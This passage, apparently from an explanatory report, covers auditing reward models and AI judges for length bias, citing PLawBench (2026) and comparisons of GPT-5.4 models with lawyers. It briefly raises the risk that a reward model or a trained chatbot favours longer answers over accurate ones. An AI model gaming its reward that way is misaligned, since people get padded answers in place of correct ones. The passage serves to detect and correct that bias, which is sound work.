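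A negative coefficient doesn't prove that the annotators made a mistake. As with pooled labels, a reward model can give accuracy too little weight even if every annotator's judgement was sound. Researchers can use the probabilities to check the annotators' judgement and the regression to correct the reward model.

The company can also use the verified pairs to choose the AI judge that is right most often. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of AI on legal work, compared three candidate judges with three legal experts, who graded answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area. It chose Gemini-3.0-Pro-Preview, whose scores correlated best with the experts'. But correlation with experts can't reveal a preference that the experts and the judge share. When Yang and colleagues had AI models compare the legal outputs, GPT-5.4-mini's rankings were closer to the lawyers' than those of the larger GPT-5.4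 (a correlation of 0.611 against 0.375). The smaller model may have judged the work better, or it may have relied on length, as the lawyers seem to have done.

After training a chatbot on the corrected reward, the team should repeat the audit on the chatbot's new answers, because training may have weakened the link between length and quality.
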